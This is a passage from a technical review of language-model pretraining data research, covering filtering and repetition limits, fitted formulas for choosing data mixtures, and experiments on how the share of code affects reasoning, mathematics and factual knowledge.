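Ardalani and colleagues warn against choosing data with small experiments, but Magnusson and colleagues found that such experiments gave the right answer four times out of five. Ardalani's group compared loss, partly by extending curves far beyond the models they had trained, while Magnusson's group compared test scores at a size they had trained. Magnusson's group also often saw curves cross, though they could not always distinguish this from noise.

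### When the filtered text runs out

Most of these experiments start with far more text than they need. In their standard test at 6.9 billion parameters, Li and colleagues drew 138 billion training tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion, 57 times as many. A filter can discard nearly all of such a pool without any text having to be repeated in training. Large training runs lack this surplus. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run as long as Qwen 3's would go through it more than nine times. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found up to four passes over the same text did little harm and further repetition brought diminishing returns.

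The strictest filter in a small experiment may therefore be too strict for a long run. To address this, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on data that repeated the best pages more often than merely good ones, instead of using every page above a threshold equally often. In their tests with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, this worked better than a threshold at every level of repetition they tried.

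Another option is to improve pages that just miss the threshold. *From Data to Device* (2026) adapts FineWeb-Edu's classifier to German and rewrites pages with middling scores instead of discarding them. Ardalani and colleagues found that mixing rewritten and original pages gave lower loss than either alone, although the best proportion changed with the amount of compute.

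## Fitted formulas that predict a good data mixture

After filtering several sources of text, a developer must decide how much of each to use. The shares must sum to one, so raising the share of code lowers the share of something else. Testing every mixture is impractical, since seven sources in steps of 10 percentage points already allow 8,008. Researchers therefore train small models on a sample of mixtures, use the results to predict which other mixtures would do well, and train the large model on the most promising one.

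Which mixture is best depends on which losses the developer most wants to lower. Formally, the aim is to find the shares p₁ to pₘ that minimize

w₁ × L₁(p) + w₂ × L₂(p) + …

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the large model's losses on different kinds of text, and the weights w express how much each kind matters to the developer.

### A two-source example

Suppose a corpus contains only ordinary text and code, and r is the share of code. With invented numbers, the losses might be

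text loss = 2.0 + 0.8 × exp(−2(1 − r))

code loss = 1.0 + 0.8 × exp(−6r)

Each loss has a floor, plus a part that shrinks as the matching source gets a larger share. If both losses matter equally, the best r is the point where a little more code lowers the code loss exactly as much as it raises the text loss:

2 × exp(−2(1 − r)) = 6 × exp(−6r)

This gives r = (2 + ln 3)/8, or about 0.39. If text matters three times as much, the left side triples and the best r falls to 0.25. Moving from 39% to 25% code lowers the text loss from 2.23 to 2.18 and raises the code loss from 1.08 to 1.18. Two developers with the same data and formulas can therefore correctly choose different mixtures. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* recommends a code share of 15 to 25%, which is a similar compromise between text and code performance.

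The example also has a fairly flat minimum. With equal weights, any code share from 30% to 50% keeps the average loss within about 0.01 of the lowest value. This means that a somewhat inaccurate formula can still lead to a good mixture, but also that experiments can rarely identify the best share exactly.

### Three ways to choose the shares

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained two small models with 280 million parameters each. They trained the first, the reference model, on the corpus's default shares. While training the second, the proxy model, they measured how far its loss on each source exceeded the reference model's. Inherently unpredictable text gives both models a high loss, so a large excess suggests text that the proxy could still learn. At each step, the method multiplies the weight of source i by exp(λᵢ), where λᵢ is the excess loss on that source, and rescales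 the weights to sum to one, so sources on which the proxy lags count for more in its training. The average weights over the run become the shares for the large model.

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the Pile with the resulting mixture. On five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, it scored 6.5 points higher than a model trained on the default shares. After 75,000 steps, it matched the score the other model reached after 200,000. The two small runs took 8% as much compute as the large one.

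The new mixture raised Common Crawl's share of the tokens from 11%, by Xie and colleagues' count, to 61%, and cut GitHub code's share from 4.3% to 1.8%. Loss still fell on all 22 sources, including GitHub. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and that what it learns from other sources carries over. But the result depended on the proxy. The mixture from the smaller proxy lowered the large model's average loss from 1.64 to 1.40, while a different mixture, from a proxy with 1 billion parameters, lowered it only to 1.54. So DoReMi improved on the default shares but did not reliably find the best ones.

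Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, instead trained 512 very small models, nominally with 1 million parameters each, on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. They then fitted decision trees that predict a model's loss on Common Crawl pages from each source's share of its training data. Predicting the loss for a million new mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the averaged mixture.

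This approach assumes that small and large models rank mixtures in the same order, an assumption *DataDecide* tested for whole corpora. It held well here. On 64 mixtures not used to fit the decision trees, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models. Training on the chosen mixture gave an average score of 47.3 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's default shares and 46.8 for DoReMi's. But training on Common Crawl alone also gave 46.8, so a developer could have obtained most of the gain over the default without a fitted formula.

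Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, wrote the relation between shares and loss as an explicit formula. For each kind of test text i,

Lᵢ = cᵢ + aᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + tᵢ₂p₂ + … + tᵢₘpₘ)

The invented example above has this form. The constant cᵢ is the floor, and tᵢⱼ measures how strongly training source j affects loss on text i. If t is −3 for code and 0 for web pages, moving 10 percentage points from web pages to code multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by exp(−0.3), or about 0.74.

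To fit the formula, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures of the seven sources in the RedPajama corpus. They extrapolated how loss changed with model size and training length to predict each mixture's loss for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and fitted the formula to those predictions. They then trained a model at that scale on the resulting mixture. It performed about as well as a model trained for 48% more steps on RedPajama's default mixture.

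| Method | Small models | Large model | Reported gain over default shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 2, with 280 million parameters | 8 billion parameters | 6.5 points on five tasks |
| RegMix | 512, with a nominal 1 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | 2.2 points on 14 benchmarks |
| Data Mixing Laws | 20 mixtures at four sizes, 70 to 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Equivalent to 48% more training steps |

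### Comparisons on the same data

The gains in the table come from different corpora and tests, so they do not show which method is best. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on one corpus, SlimPajama, using small GPT-2 models. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 35.4% with equal shares for every source, 35.4% with Data Mixing Laws, 35.7% with RegMix and 36.5% with DoReMi. Models this small score close to chance on some of the tests, so the differences may be noise, but the comparison does not show the large gains that the original papers report.

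*Chameleon* (2025) introduces another method and compares its mixture with the one from Data Mixing Laws. Models trained on the Data Mixing Laws mixture were better at predicting research papers and code, while those trained on Chameleon's were better at predicting books and web pages. Which mixture is better overall depends on how much each kind of text matters. The comparison also puts Data Mixing Laws at a disadvantage, because its shares had been chosen for a different corpus.

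Part of the inconsistency may come from poor estimates. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing methods all assume some relation between data shares and loss, even when they don't state it. Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute the methods' uneven results to often inaccurate parameters in that relation.

The best mixture can also change with scale. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, point out that code and mathematics are relatively predictable text. Such text can speed up learning when the training budget is small, but it adds less as the budget grows, while varied web pages become more important. If so, mixtures chosen using small runs will tend to contain too much code for larger runs.

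*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) builds the mixture into the loss law in two ways. In the simpler version, the mixture changes only E, the loss that remains at infinite scale:

L = E(p) + A/N^α + B/D^β

In one version of the formula, A and B do not depend on the mixture, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the other version they do, so the best shares can change as the model or the training run grows. A model trained with shares chosen to minimize average loss across the sources scored 32 on MMLU, compared with 30 for equal shares and 37 for shares chosen for a different target. The choice of target therefore mattered more on this test than optimizing the average did.

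*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also includes model size in its formula. Its mixtures beat those of other methods on models with up to 55 billion parameters, though only 1.2 billion of these are active for each token.

### Choosing the mixture for Olmo 3

While developing Olmo 3, Chen, Murray and colleagues tested the design choices on which earlier methods disagree, and they report the results in *Olmix*. In most tests, the sources were 24 topics within a web corpus. They judged each mixture by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and measuring how well it predicted the correct answers to 52 mathematics, code and question-answering tasks, in bits per byte (lower is better).

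The number of small runs needed grew only in proportion to the number of sources. About three runs per source were enough, or 75 runs for 24 topics. With at least that many, the exponential formula from Data Mixing Laws made the best predictions. Decision trees like RegMix's needed more than 118 runs to fit well, and another formula did best with only 25. Earlier papers may have disagreed about the best formula partly because they used different numbers of runs.

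Predicting the loss on each task separately gave a better mixture than predicting the average loss directly (0.765 against 0.774 bits per byte). The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best in practice, because an exact search favors mixtures whose loss is predicted too low. Adding a small penalty for moving away from shares proportional to each source's size gave better results.

Olmix also found, by inspecting RegMix's published code, that RegMix's "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters. This resolves an apparent conflict between the two papers, since RegMix reported success with these models while 1-million-parameter models proved unreliable in Olmix's tests.

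A formula that assumes unlimited data can recommend more of a source than exists. If code makes up 5% of the available text and 40% of a training run as long as the whole corpus, the run passes over the code eight times. Olmix therefore requires

pⱼ ≤ k × nⱼ/D

where nⱼ is the number of available tokens in source j, D is the length of the run and k is the largest allowed number of passes. With k = 4, applying this limit only when choosing the final mixture worked best. Applying it to the small runs as well gave worse results, probably because those runs then covered a narrower range of mixtures. Applying it to the small runs alone was not enough, because the chosen mixture still passed over one source five times.

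Developers also add, remove and revise sources during development, and each change could require a new set of small runs. Olmix avoids most of these runs by keeping the proportions among unchanged sources fixed. Suppose three sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developer adds a fourth. Olmix treats the old three as one block and only has to find the split between the block and the new source. If the block gets 40%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

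Over five such changes, ending with 64 sources, this approach used 216 small runs and improved the final measure by 11.6% over natural shares. Recalculating every share each time used 832 runs and improved it by 12.2%. The approach works less well when old and new sources affect the same skills. For example, adding a code dataset changes how useful web pages about software are, so the developers recalculated the share of those pages too. This used 272 runs and raised the gain to 12.0%.

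### Scarce sources and repetition

Small runs can repeat text less often than the large run, even when repetition in the large run is limited. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the effect of this difference. They mixed web pages with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles containing 117 million tokens, and looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on other WikiText articles.

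For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, which repeats its articles about five times. But runs one-sixteenth as long suggested 100%. Training only on WikiText at that length repeats it just twice, so the short runs could not show the harm from heavy repetition.

Their fix is to shrink the dataset along with the run. Let T be the length of the full run, h the share of the scarce source and n its size. If the small run uses 1/S of the tokens and keeps only 1/S of the scarce documents, the number of repeats is

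(h × T/S) / (n/S) = h × T/n

which is the same as in the full run. With S = 16 and a 15% share, the small run draws about 35 million tokens from a set of 7.3 million, again about five passes. The corrected short runs predicted the best share to within 10 percentage points. Extending a straight line through uncorrected results at two lengths was about as accurate, but needed three times as much training. The correction failed for a model with 30 million parameters, which did best with about 24 repeats in the full run and had too little distinct text left in the shrunken dataset.

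The earlier finding that about four passes do little harm came from experiments that repeated the whole corpus. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) repeated one scarce source within a large supply of fresh text. They trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters, using scarce sources such as German text, mathematics and highly rated web pages. Loss on the scarce source was often lowest after 15 to 20 repeats, apparently because the fresh text delayed overfitting.

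Their formula replaces the repeated tokens with a smaller amount of equivalent fresh text. A source with n distinct tokens, repeated r times, counts as

n × [1 + r₁ × (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

where r₁ controls how quickly repeats lose value. If r₁ were 10, an invented figure, four passes would be worth 3.6 passes over fresh text and 20 would be worth 9.5, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11. The formula then adds the fresh text from the other source to get the total effective data.

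The best number of repeats rises with the length of training and falls with model size. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues' largest model did best with only five repeats. They trained it on about three tokens per parameter, while Sedova and colleagues used about 100. Olmix's limit of four passes may be stricter than necessary for a small source. But Sedova and colleagues measured loss only on the scarce kind of text, and a developer who wants broad ability may prefer fewer repeats.

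They also tested whether to repeat the best web pages or accept somewhat worse ones. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss was 2.80 when the scarce source contained only the top 1% of pages and 2.33 when it contained the top 10%. In shorter runs, up to about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% did better than the top 10%, so the best filter depends on the length of the run.

In the median case, following the formula's recommendations still wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with using the best mixture. Following a formula that treats repeated tokens as new wasted 88%. When Sedova and colleagues used smaller models to predict the losses of the largest, accounting for repetition improved the predictions only slightly.

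### Causes and later training

Formulas fitted to the results of some data mixtures can predict the loss from similar mixtures, often at a larger scale. But a formula can predict that a source will help without explaining why. In RegMix's linear version, for example, a larger share of philosophy papers seems to lower the loss on every other source. The coefficient fitted to a source also depends on what text that source replaces.

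Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, call the fitted laws "black boxes" and propose a mechanism behind them. They assume that a model learns common skills, such as basic grammar, from every source, and rare skills that are specific to each source. The model has limited capacity for rare skills, so raising the share of code makes it learn more code skills and fewer skills from other sources. Sources that are harder to learn also need more examples. A formula based on these ideas fitted measured losses better than earlier ones, with fewer adjustable numbers. This supports the explanation, though different mechanisms could produce similar curves.

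The mixture with the lowest predicted loss may also not produce the best instruction-tuned model. DoReMi and RegMix tested their mixtures on tasks that do not include programming. Olmix includes programming, but it chooses shares by how well a model predicts benchmark answers, which favors text that resembles the benchmarks. All three compared base models, without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. If code helps mainly by making later training more effective, a formula fitted to base models will give it too small a share.

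## Pretraining experiments that change the share of code

Many developers believe that training on code makes a language model better at reasoning in general, not only at programming. Fu, Peng and Khot's essay proposed this for GPT-3.5, but the released models differed in too many ways to test it. A better test is to pretrain models from scratch on different amounts of code and keep everything else the same. Three careful studies that did this seem to contradict one another. In one, code improved reasoning about everyday situations. In another, it improved arithmetic but harmed some language and knowledge tasks. In the third, it lowered scores in advanced mathematics.

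### Everyday reasoning with and without code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their text came from SlimPajama, from which they removed GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Most of their code came from public GitHub repositories. The main comparison used four recipes of 400 billion tokens each:

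- Text only.
- Balanced: half text and half code throughout.
- Balanced, then text: 200 billion tokens of the balanced mixture, then 200 billion of mostly text.
- Code, then text: 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion of mostly text.

The "text" stage of the last two recipes still contained 10% code, to avoid an abrupt change of data. Every model then went through a cooldown on a final 40 billion tokens of higher-quality text, mathematics, instructions and code. Code made up 20% of the cooldown, even for the text-only model.

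The table shows the results at 470 million parameters. The reasoning score averages 11 tests that don't involve mathematics, including HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC-Easy. The knowledge score averages two sets of factual questions, and the programming score averages HumanEval and MBPP. Token counts are in billions and exclude the cooldown.

| Recipe | Text | Code | Reasoning | Knowledge | Programming | Reasoning after cooldown | Knowledge after cooldown |
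|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 54.1 | 11.1 |
| Balanced | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 53.2 | 11.1 |
| Balanced, then text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 54.9 | 10.9 |
| Code, then text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 52.1 | 10.3 |

Before the cooldown, reasoning was 8.2% higher than with text only for the balanced-then-text model and 8.8% higher for the code-then-text model. These are relative gains, equal to about 4 points. The balanced-then-text model's 4.2% gain in knowledge is only 0.4 points. (The paper's prose gives the balanced model a 3.2% gain in reasoning, but the scores above imply 5.7%.)

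After the cooldown, most of the advantage disappeared. In reasoning, the balanced-then-text model scored 0.8 points above the text-only model, and the code-then-text model scored 2 points below it. By then, the text-only model had trained on 8 billion tokens of code, so a little code at the end may provide most of the benefit. Alternatively, the cooldown's better data and falling learning rate may matter more than the earlier mixture. Results from a text-only model with a code-free cooldown could help distinguish these explanations, but Aryabumi and colleagues report only that model's GSM8K result.

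A code-free cooldown of the balanced-then-text model improved knowledge by 3.1% but did not improve reasoning or programming. The cooldown with code improved reasoning by 3.6%, knowledge by 10.1% and programming by 20%. This is evidence for including code late in pretraining, but that gain in reasoning was under 2 points, and other factors can make differences of that size. A balanced model scored 52.0 in reasoning after 200 billion tokens and 51.8 after 400 billion, so doubling the training did not help. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on text in two stages, so part of the two-stage models' lead could come from the staging.

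To find the best share of code, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six more models from scratch, each on 200 billion tokens. The table shows how the scores differ from those of the model without code:

| Code share | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | about the same or better | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Reasoning was best at 25% code, while programming improved steadily up to 100%. Liu and colleagues also conclude that code helps natural-language reasoning and that 15 to 25% is the best share, although this conclusion fits their regression poorly.

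The quality of the code mattered too. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of a code-only model's data with synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions, reasoning scores rose by 9% and programming scores by 45%. The synthetic set has 3.2 billion tokens, so the model must have seen it about six times. These gains are relative to a model that had trained on no ordinary text and was poor at language. In the balanced-then-text recipe, synthetic code raised reasoning scores by only 2%, or about one point, but programming scores by 35%.

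A language model also judged open-ended answers to 200 requests unrelated to code. Before the cooldown, models with code beat the text-only model by 6.6 percentage points, or about 13 requests. After it, the balanced-then-text model led by 4 points, or 8 requests. Differences this small are weak evidence, especially since such judges tend to favor longer answers.

The 2.8-billion-parameter models showed a similar trade-off between language and programming. The two recipes that ended with mostly text beat the balanced one by 6 to 7% in reasoning but scored more than 40% lower in programming.

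### Code in place of text and code on top of text

In all of these experiments, code replaced text, so a drop in performance could be due to the missing text. Adding code without removing text avoids this problem but makes training longer. In an earlier experiment by Yingwei Ma and colleagues, the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, while the models without code were trained on about 26.5 billion.

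Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used both designs. In the competitive design, the total stays at 132 billion tokens, and a code share m leaves (1 − m) × 132 billion for language. In the additive design, language stays at 132 billion tokens, and the total grows to

N_total = 132 billion / (1 − m)

They also trained text-only controls with the same totals as the additive models. At 25% code, the designs compare as follows, in billions of tokens:

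| Design | Language | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 99 | 33 | 132 |
| Additive | 132 | 44 | 176 |
| Text-only control | 176 | 0 | 176 |

The models had 374 million parameters, and Petty and colleagues trained five for each mixture, with different random seeds. The code share went up to 90% in the competitive design and 50% in the additive one. For each task they fitted a straight line,

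score = α + β × m

so a slope β of 0.10 means that each additional 10 percentage points of code goes with a gain of 1 point.

Code helped most on translating sentences into a logical notation. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula that marks the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The test sentences combine familiar words and phrases in ways absent from the fine-tuning examples. On the harder sentences, which use familiar structures in new places, accuracy rose with the share of code, with a slope of 0.147 in the competitive design and 0.165 in the additive one. The slope was slightly negative in the text-only controls, so longer training does not explain the gain. On the easier sentences, which only put a familiar word in a new role, extra text helped about as much as extra code.

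Petty and colleagues conclude that code helped the models work out which word fills which role, rather than simply teaching them to write well-formed formulas. In most conditions, code had little effect on whether the parentheses in the answers balanced, or made them balance slightly less often.

Arithmetic improved as well. For problems with five-digit numbers, the slope was 0.121 in the competitive design and 0.397 in the additive one. In the competitive design, scores peaked at 40 to 50% code and then tended to fall. The tests were multiple-choice and did not always require an exact calculation, since the wrong answers to one multiplication problem included "banana" and "house". The steeper additive slope may also reflect the extra training, which can't be ruled out because the reported arithmetic results do not include the text-only controls.

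Scores on some language and knowledge tasks fell as the share of code rose. On a general-knowledge test, the slope was −0.084 in the competitive design and −0.097 in the additive one. The additive models had trained on as much text as the model without code, so missing text cannot explain their loss. Scores also fell on a test of identifying the shared part of several words. On a test of turning active sentences into passive ones, the slope was −0.416 in the competitive design and −0.263 in the additive one. But the slope was also −0.193 in the text-only controls, so much of the additive decline may have nothing to do with code, although the controls scored higher overall.

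Many of these trends are noisy. R² should give the share of the variation that a fitted line explains, but the paper's R² figures are close to 1 even for almost flat lines, so they probably show the unexplained share instead. If so, code share explains 59% of the variation on the harder logic sentences in the competitive design, but only about 10% in competitive arithmetic and 3% in the additive version of the passive-sentence task.

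Petty and colleagues fitted a line relating performance to the share of code for each non-programming task in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tests. They then shuffled the code shares among the results and refitted the lines to see what slopes chance would produce. In the competitive design, the real slopes on multiple-choice tasks varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and their upper quartile was higher (p = 0.006), but the average slope was not significantly different. Code therefore changed what the models were good at and helped considerably on some tasks, but the test gives no clear evidence that it improved performance on average. Petty and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that code "tends to improve performance" in aggregate at a significant level.

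### Standalone programs and advanced mathematics

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, defined code much more narrowly. They divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The code domain contained only standalone functions, scripts and other program segments, without comments or explanations. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other text with embedded code went into the mixed domain.

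They then trained mixture-of-experts models with and without the code domain, keeping the mixed domain in both. When they removed code, they increased all the other domains proportionally to keep the total number of training tokens the same. The runs probably used only a small part of the corpus. They lasted 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences, or about 200 billion tokens if each sequence had 4,096 tokens, a common length.

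The model trained with standalone code scored 14.38% lower in mathematics, on average, than the model without it. The loss was larger on harder tests:

| Test | Change in score from including standalone code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% |
| CMath | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.2% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% |
| MATH | −22.6% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.5% |

Including code also lowered scores by 2.1% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, and by 2.4% on HellaSwag. Programming scores fell sharply when the code was removed.

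The changes in mathematics are relative, and they look dramatic partly because the scores on hard tests are low. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, two of them ordinary (dense) models that use the whole network for every token. Each cell shows the score with code, then the score without it:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
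| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 27.0, 29.6 | 22.8, 25.6 | 7.4, 7.0 | 4.2, 0.6 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 64.6, 63.1 | 38.0, 45.4 | 18.0, 14.3 | 15.6, 12.9 |
| 16 experts | 46.4, 49.7 | 24.0, 27.0 | 9.9, 13.2 | 14.2, 10.8 |
| 32 experts | 54.6, 56.5 | 26.4, 33.6 | 9.9, 13.6 | 10.2, 9.3 |

Removing code raised MATH-500 scores by 3 to 7 points in every model. But it lowered OlympiadBench scores in every model, which is the opposite of the main result. Minerva-Math has only 272 questions, so even the largest gap in favor of removing code, for the 32-expert model, amounts to just ten questions.

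Removing code raised the reported mathematics averages by 1.3 to 5.0 points. Averaging the individual scores listed for each model gives smaller gains of 0.9 to 2.1 points. The 16-expert and 32-expert models also have identical MMLU scores to two decimal places, which suggests copying errors. Zhao and colleagues' statement that the trends hold across all their models is true of MATH-500 and of the average, but not of advanced mathematics in general.

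In a separate experiment, they removed the mathematics domain instead of the code. In the main model, including mathematics raised scores on two competitive programming tests, CodeForces by 37% and LiveCodeBench by 11%. It lowered scores by 17% on CruxEval, which asks what a given program does, and by 6% on MBPP. These results are even less stable across models. Mathematics raised the CruxEval score in all four other models and lowered the LiveCodeBench score in three of them.

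### Structured reasoning as an explanation

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects earlier studies attributed to code came from text that mixes code, explanation and mathematics. In their view, models learn to reason from text that lays out intermediate steps, which executable code without comments rarely does.

To test this, they looked for mathematical text organized in a similar way. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text, then used it to pick the most code-like documents from their mathematics data. These replaced some of the other mathematical text, so the total amount of mathematics stayed the same. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.6%, with gains of 23% on MATH and 48% on OlympiadBench, but GSM8K fell by 6%. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

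The experiment shows that the choice of mathematical text matters, but not that structure is the reason. The selected documents were about five times as long as problems from the MATH dataset and had more derivation steps (4.4 against 3.4). Longer solutions might help regardless of their layout. Zhao and colleagues also do not describe a run without the mixed domain, which would directly test whether mixed text produced the gains that others attributed to code.

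Other evidence fits their explanation. *MathCoder2* (2024) describes further pretraining on 19.2 billion tokens of mathematical data, 14% of which was code paired with written reasoning steps. That 14% accounted for 22% of the total gain on MATH and 27% on GSM8K. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of a code-only model's data with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange posts and notebooks, which raised reasoning by 6.3% but made programming worse. Verified Python problems helped reasoning more, however, so explanatory text may not be the only useful ingredient. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which fine-tuned models on altered code, also found that structure mattered, especially for mathematics and programming.

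### Why the results differ

The studies used different kinds of data as "code". In the code-then-text recipe, a fifth of the code data was markup, and more than half of the markup documents were Markdown files, which often contain ordinary prose such as instructions for using a program. Petty and colleagues left comments in their code, and they speculate that pairing a program with a description of what it does may be important. Zhao and colleagues removed comments from the code they tested, but kept documents that mix code and prose in every model's training data. They therefore measured the effect of adding programs without explanations to a corpus that already contained programs with them. Adding code to a corpus that contains neither kind could have a larger benefit.

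The studies also differ in what the code replaced, which may matter even more. Petty and colleagues replaced general web text, while Aryabumi and colleagues replaced text from a broader collection that included books and research papers. Neither corpus had a separate mathematics domain. In Zhao and colleagues' corpus, code replaced tokens from every other domain, including carefully selected mathematics. Suppose a corpus is 20% code, 10% mathematics and 70% other text. Removing the code and scaling up the rest raises mathematics to 12.5%, so the model without code trains on a quarter more mathematics. That alone could improve its MATH score, even if code did no harm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a larger budget for code leaves less for mathematics. To isolate the effect of code, they would have to hold the amount of mathematics fixed, as Petty and colleagues did with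 language.

The studies also test different kinds of reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues mostly tested everyday situations and short passages, Petty and colleagues tested logical notation and multi-digit arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues tested mathematics up to competition level. Aryabumi and colleagues tested GSM8K separately, and their best score was 4.1%, up from 2.9%, a difference of about 16 questions. Results from models that small provide almost no evidence about advanced mathematics.

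But the use of different tests cannot explain the whole disagreement, because some tests appear in both studies. Aryabumi and colleagues included HellaSwag and ARC-Easy in their reasoning average, which rose with code. In Zhao and colleagues' models, code lowered HellaSwag scores and mostly lowered scores on ARC-Easy, which they count as general knowledge. The results may differ because an average over 11 tests can rise while two of them fall. Zhao and colleagues' mixed domain may also have already provided whatever benefit code has for such tests.

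Model size probably matters too, though the evidence is thin, and none of the three main studies reports a dense model with more than 5 billion parameters. In Zhao and colleagues' dense models, including code lowered MMLU scores by 5.7 points at 1 billion parameters and by 1.8 points at 5 billion, as one would expect if larger models have more capacity for both code and facts. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) tested whether ordinary text helps a model learn to program. Text helped when the model was small and code was scarce, but larger models gained less or did worse. Both results suggest that the best mixture changes with model size.

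A newer statistical study seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted a scaling law to 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. The law allows each data source to change how quickly the loss on a test falls with more training. It also includes a term for each pair of sources, which measures whether the two together help more than the sum of their separate effects. This term was strongly positive for code and mathematics.

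The two findings can both be true. Hamidieh and colleagues found that mathematics data was associated with better programming, as Zhao and colleagues did for their main model on competitive programming tests. Hamidieh and colleagues measured mathematical ability with GSM8K, where Zhao and colleagues also found that code did little harm. Code and mathematics data could also make each other more useful, even though adding one leaves less room for the other when the number of tokens is fixed.

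The pairwise term is also only an association. Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models, with 30 and 150 million parameters, on mixtures that their formula predicted to be good or bad. The good mixtures beat the bad ones on all three target tests at both sizes. But they chose the mixtures using the formula's terms for single sources, so this does not test whether code and mathematics reinforce each other. At 150 million parameters, the mixture predicted to be bad for GSM8K also beat an equal mixture of all sources on that test.

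### Findings that hold up

Training on code makes models much better at programming. Petty and colleagues excluded programming tasks, but the other two studies found a gain far larger than any effect on everyday reasoning.

Factual knowledge declines when code takes up a large share of a fixed training budget. In Aryabumi and colleagues' models, the decline was slight at 25% code and severe at 75%. Petty and colleagues also found declines in general knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues found them in both dense models. A moderate amount of code need not reduce factual knowledge much, since the balanced-then-text model did about as well on factual questions as the text-only one.

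These experiments do not support the broad claim that code improves reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues found a gain of about 4 points on everyday reasoning, but it mostly disappeared after every model went through a cooldown that included code. Petty and colleagues found clear gains on tasks with formal structure but no significant change in the average. Zhao and colleagues found no general benefit from adding standalone programs to a corpus that already had mixed text and mathematics.

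The experiments also don't establish that code harms mathematics. Code improved arithmetic in Petty and colleagues' models. In Zhao and colleagues' models, it consistently lowered scores only on MATH, but it also reduced the amount of mathematics in the training data.

The best share of code also varied by task. It was 25% for everyday reasoning, 40 to 50% for arithmetic, 100% for programming and zero for factual recall.

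All of these results come from base models, and instruction tuning could erase the differences. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Magic Correlations*. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures containing 25, 35 or 45% code, then fine-tuned each model on the same instruction data. On HellaSwag, scores before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.99 for both sizes, so the mixtures that were better before remained better. On Winogrande, the correlation was −0.31 for the smaller models and 0.32 for the larger ones. The mixtures also differed in their web pages and reference texts, so these figures do not isolate the effect of code. Fan and colleagues did not test programming or mathematics, where the effects of code are largest.

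## Experiments on kinds of code and on code in fine-tuning

Pretraining experiments on code have produced different results partly because they used different kinds of text as "code". Other researchers have varied the kind of code or the training stage at which the model learns from it. Most of them fine-tuned existing models, which takes little enough compute that they could compare many versions of the same data. But those models had usually trained on a lot of code already, so the experiments measure the effect of adding a little more.

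### Code in pretraining or in instruction tuning

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared models with 2.6 billion parameters. Their text-only model was PanGu, which another team had trained on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text. They pretrained a second model on a similar amount of text plus 50 gigabytes of Python, then tuned the models on instructions with or without coding tasks.

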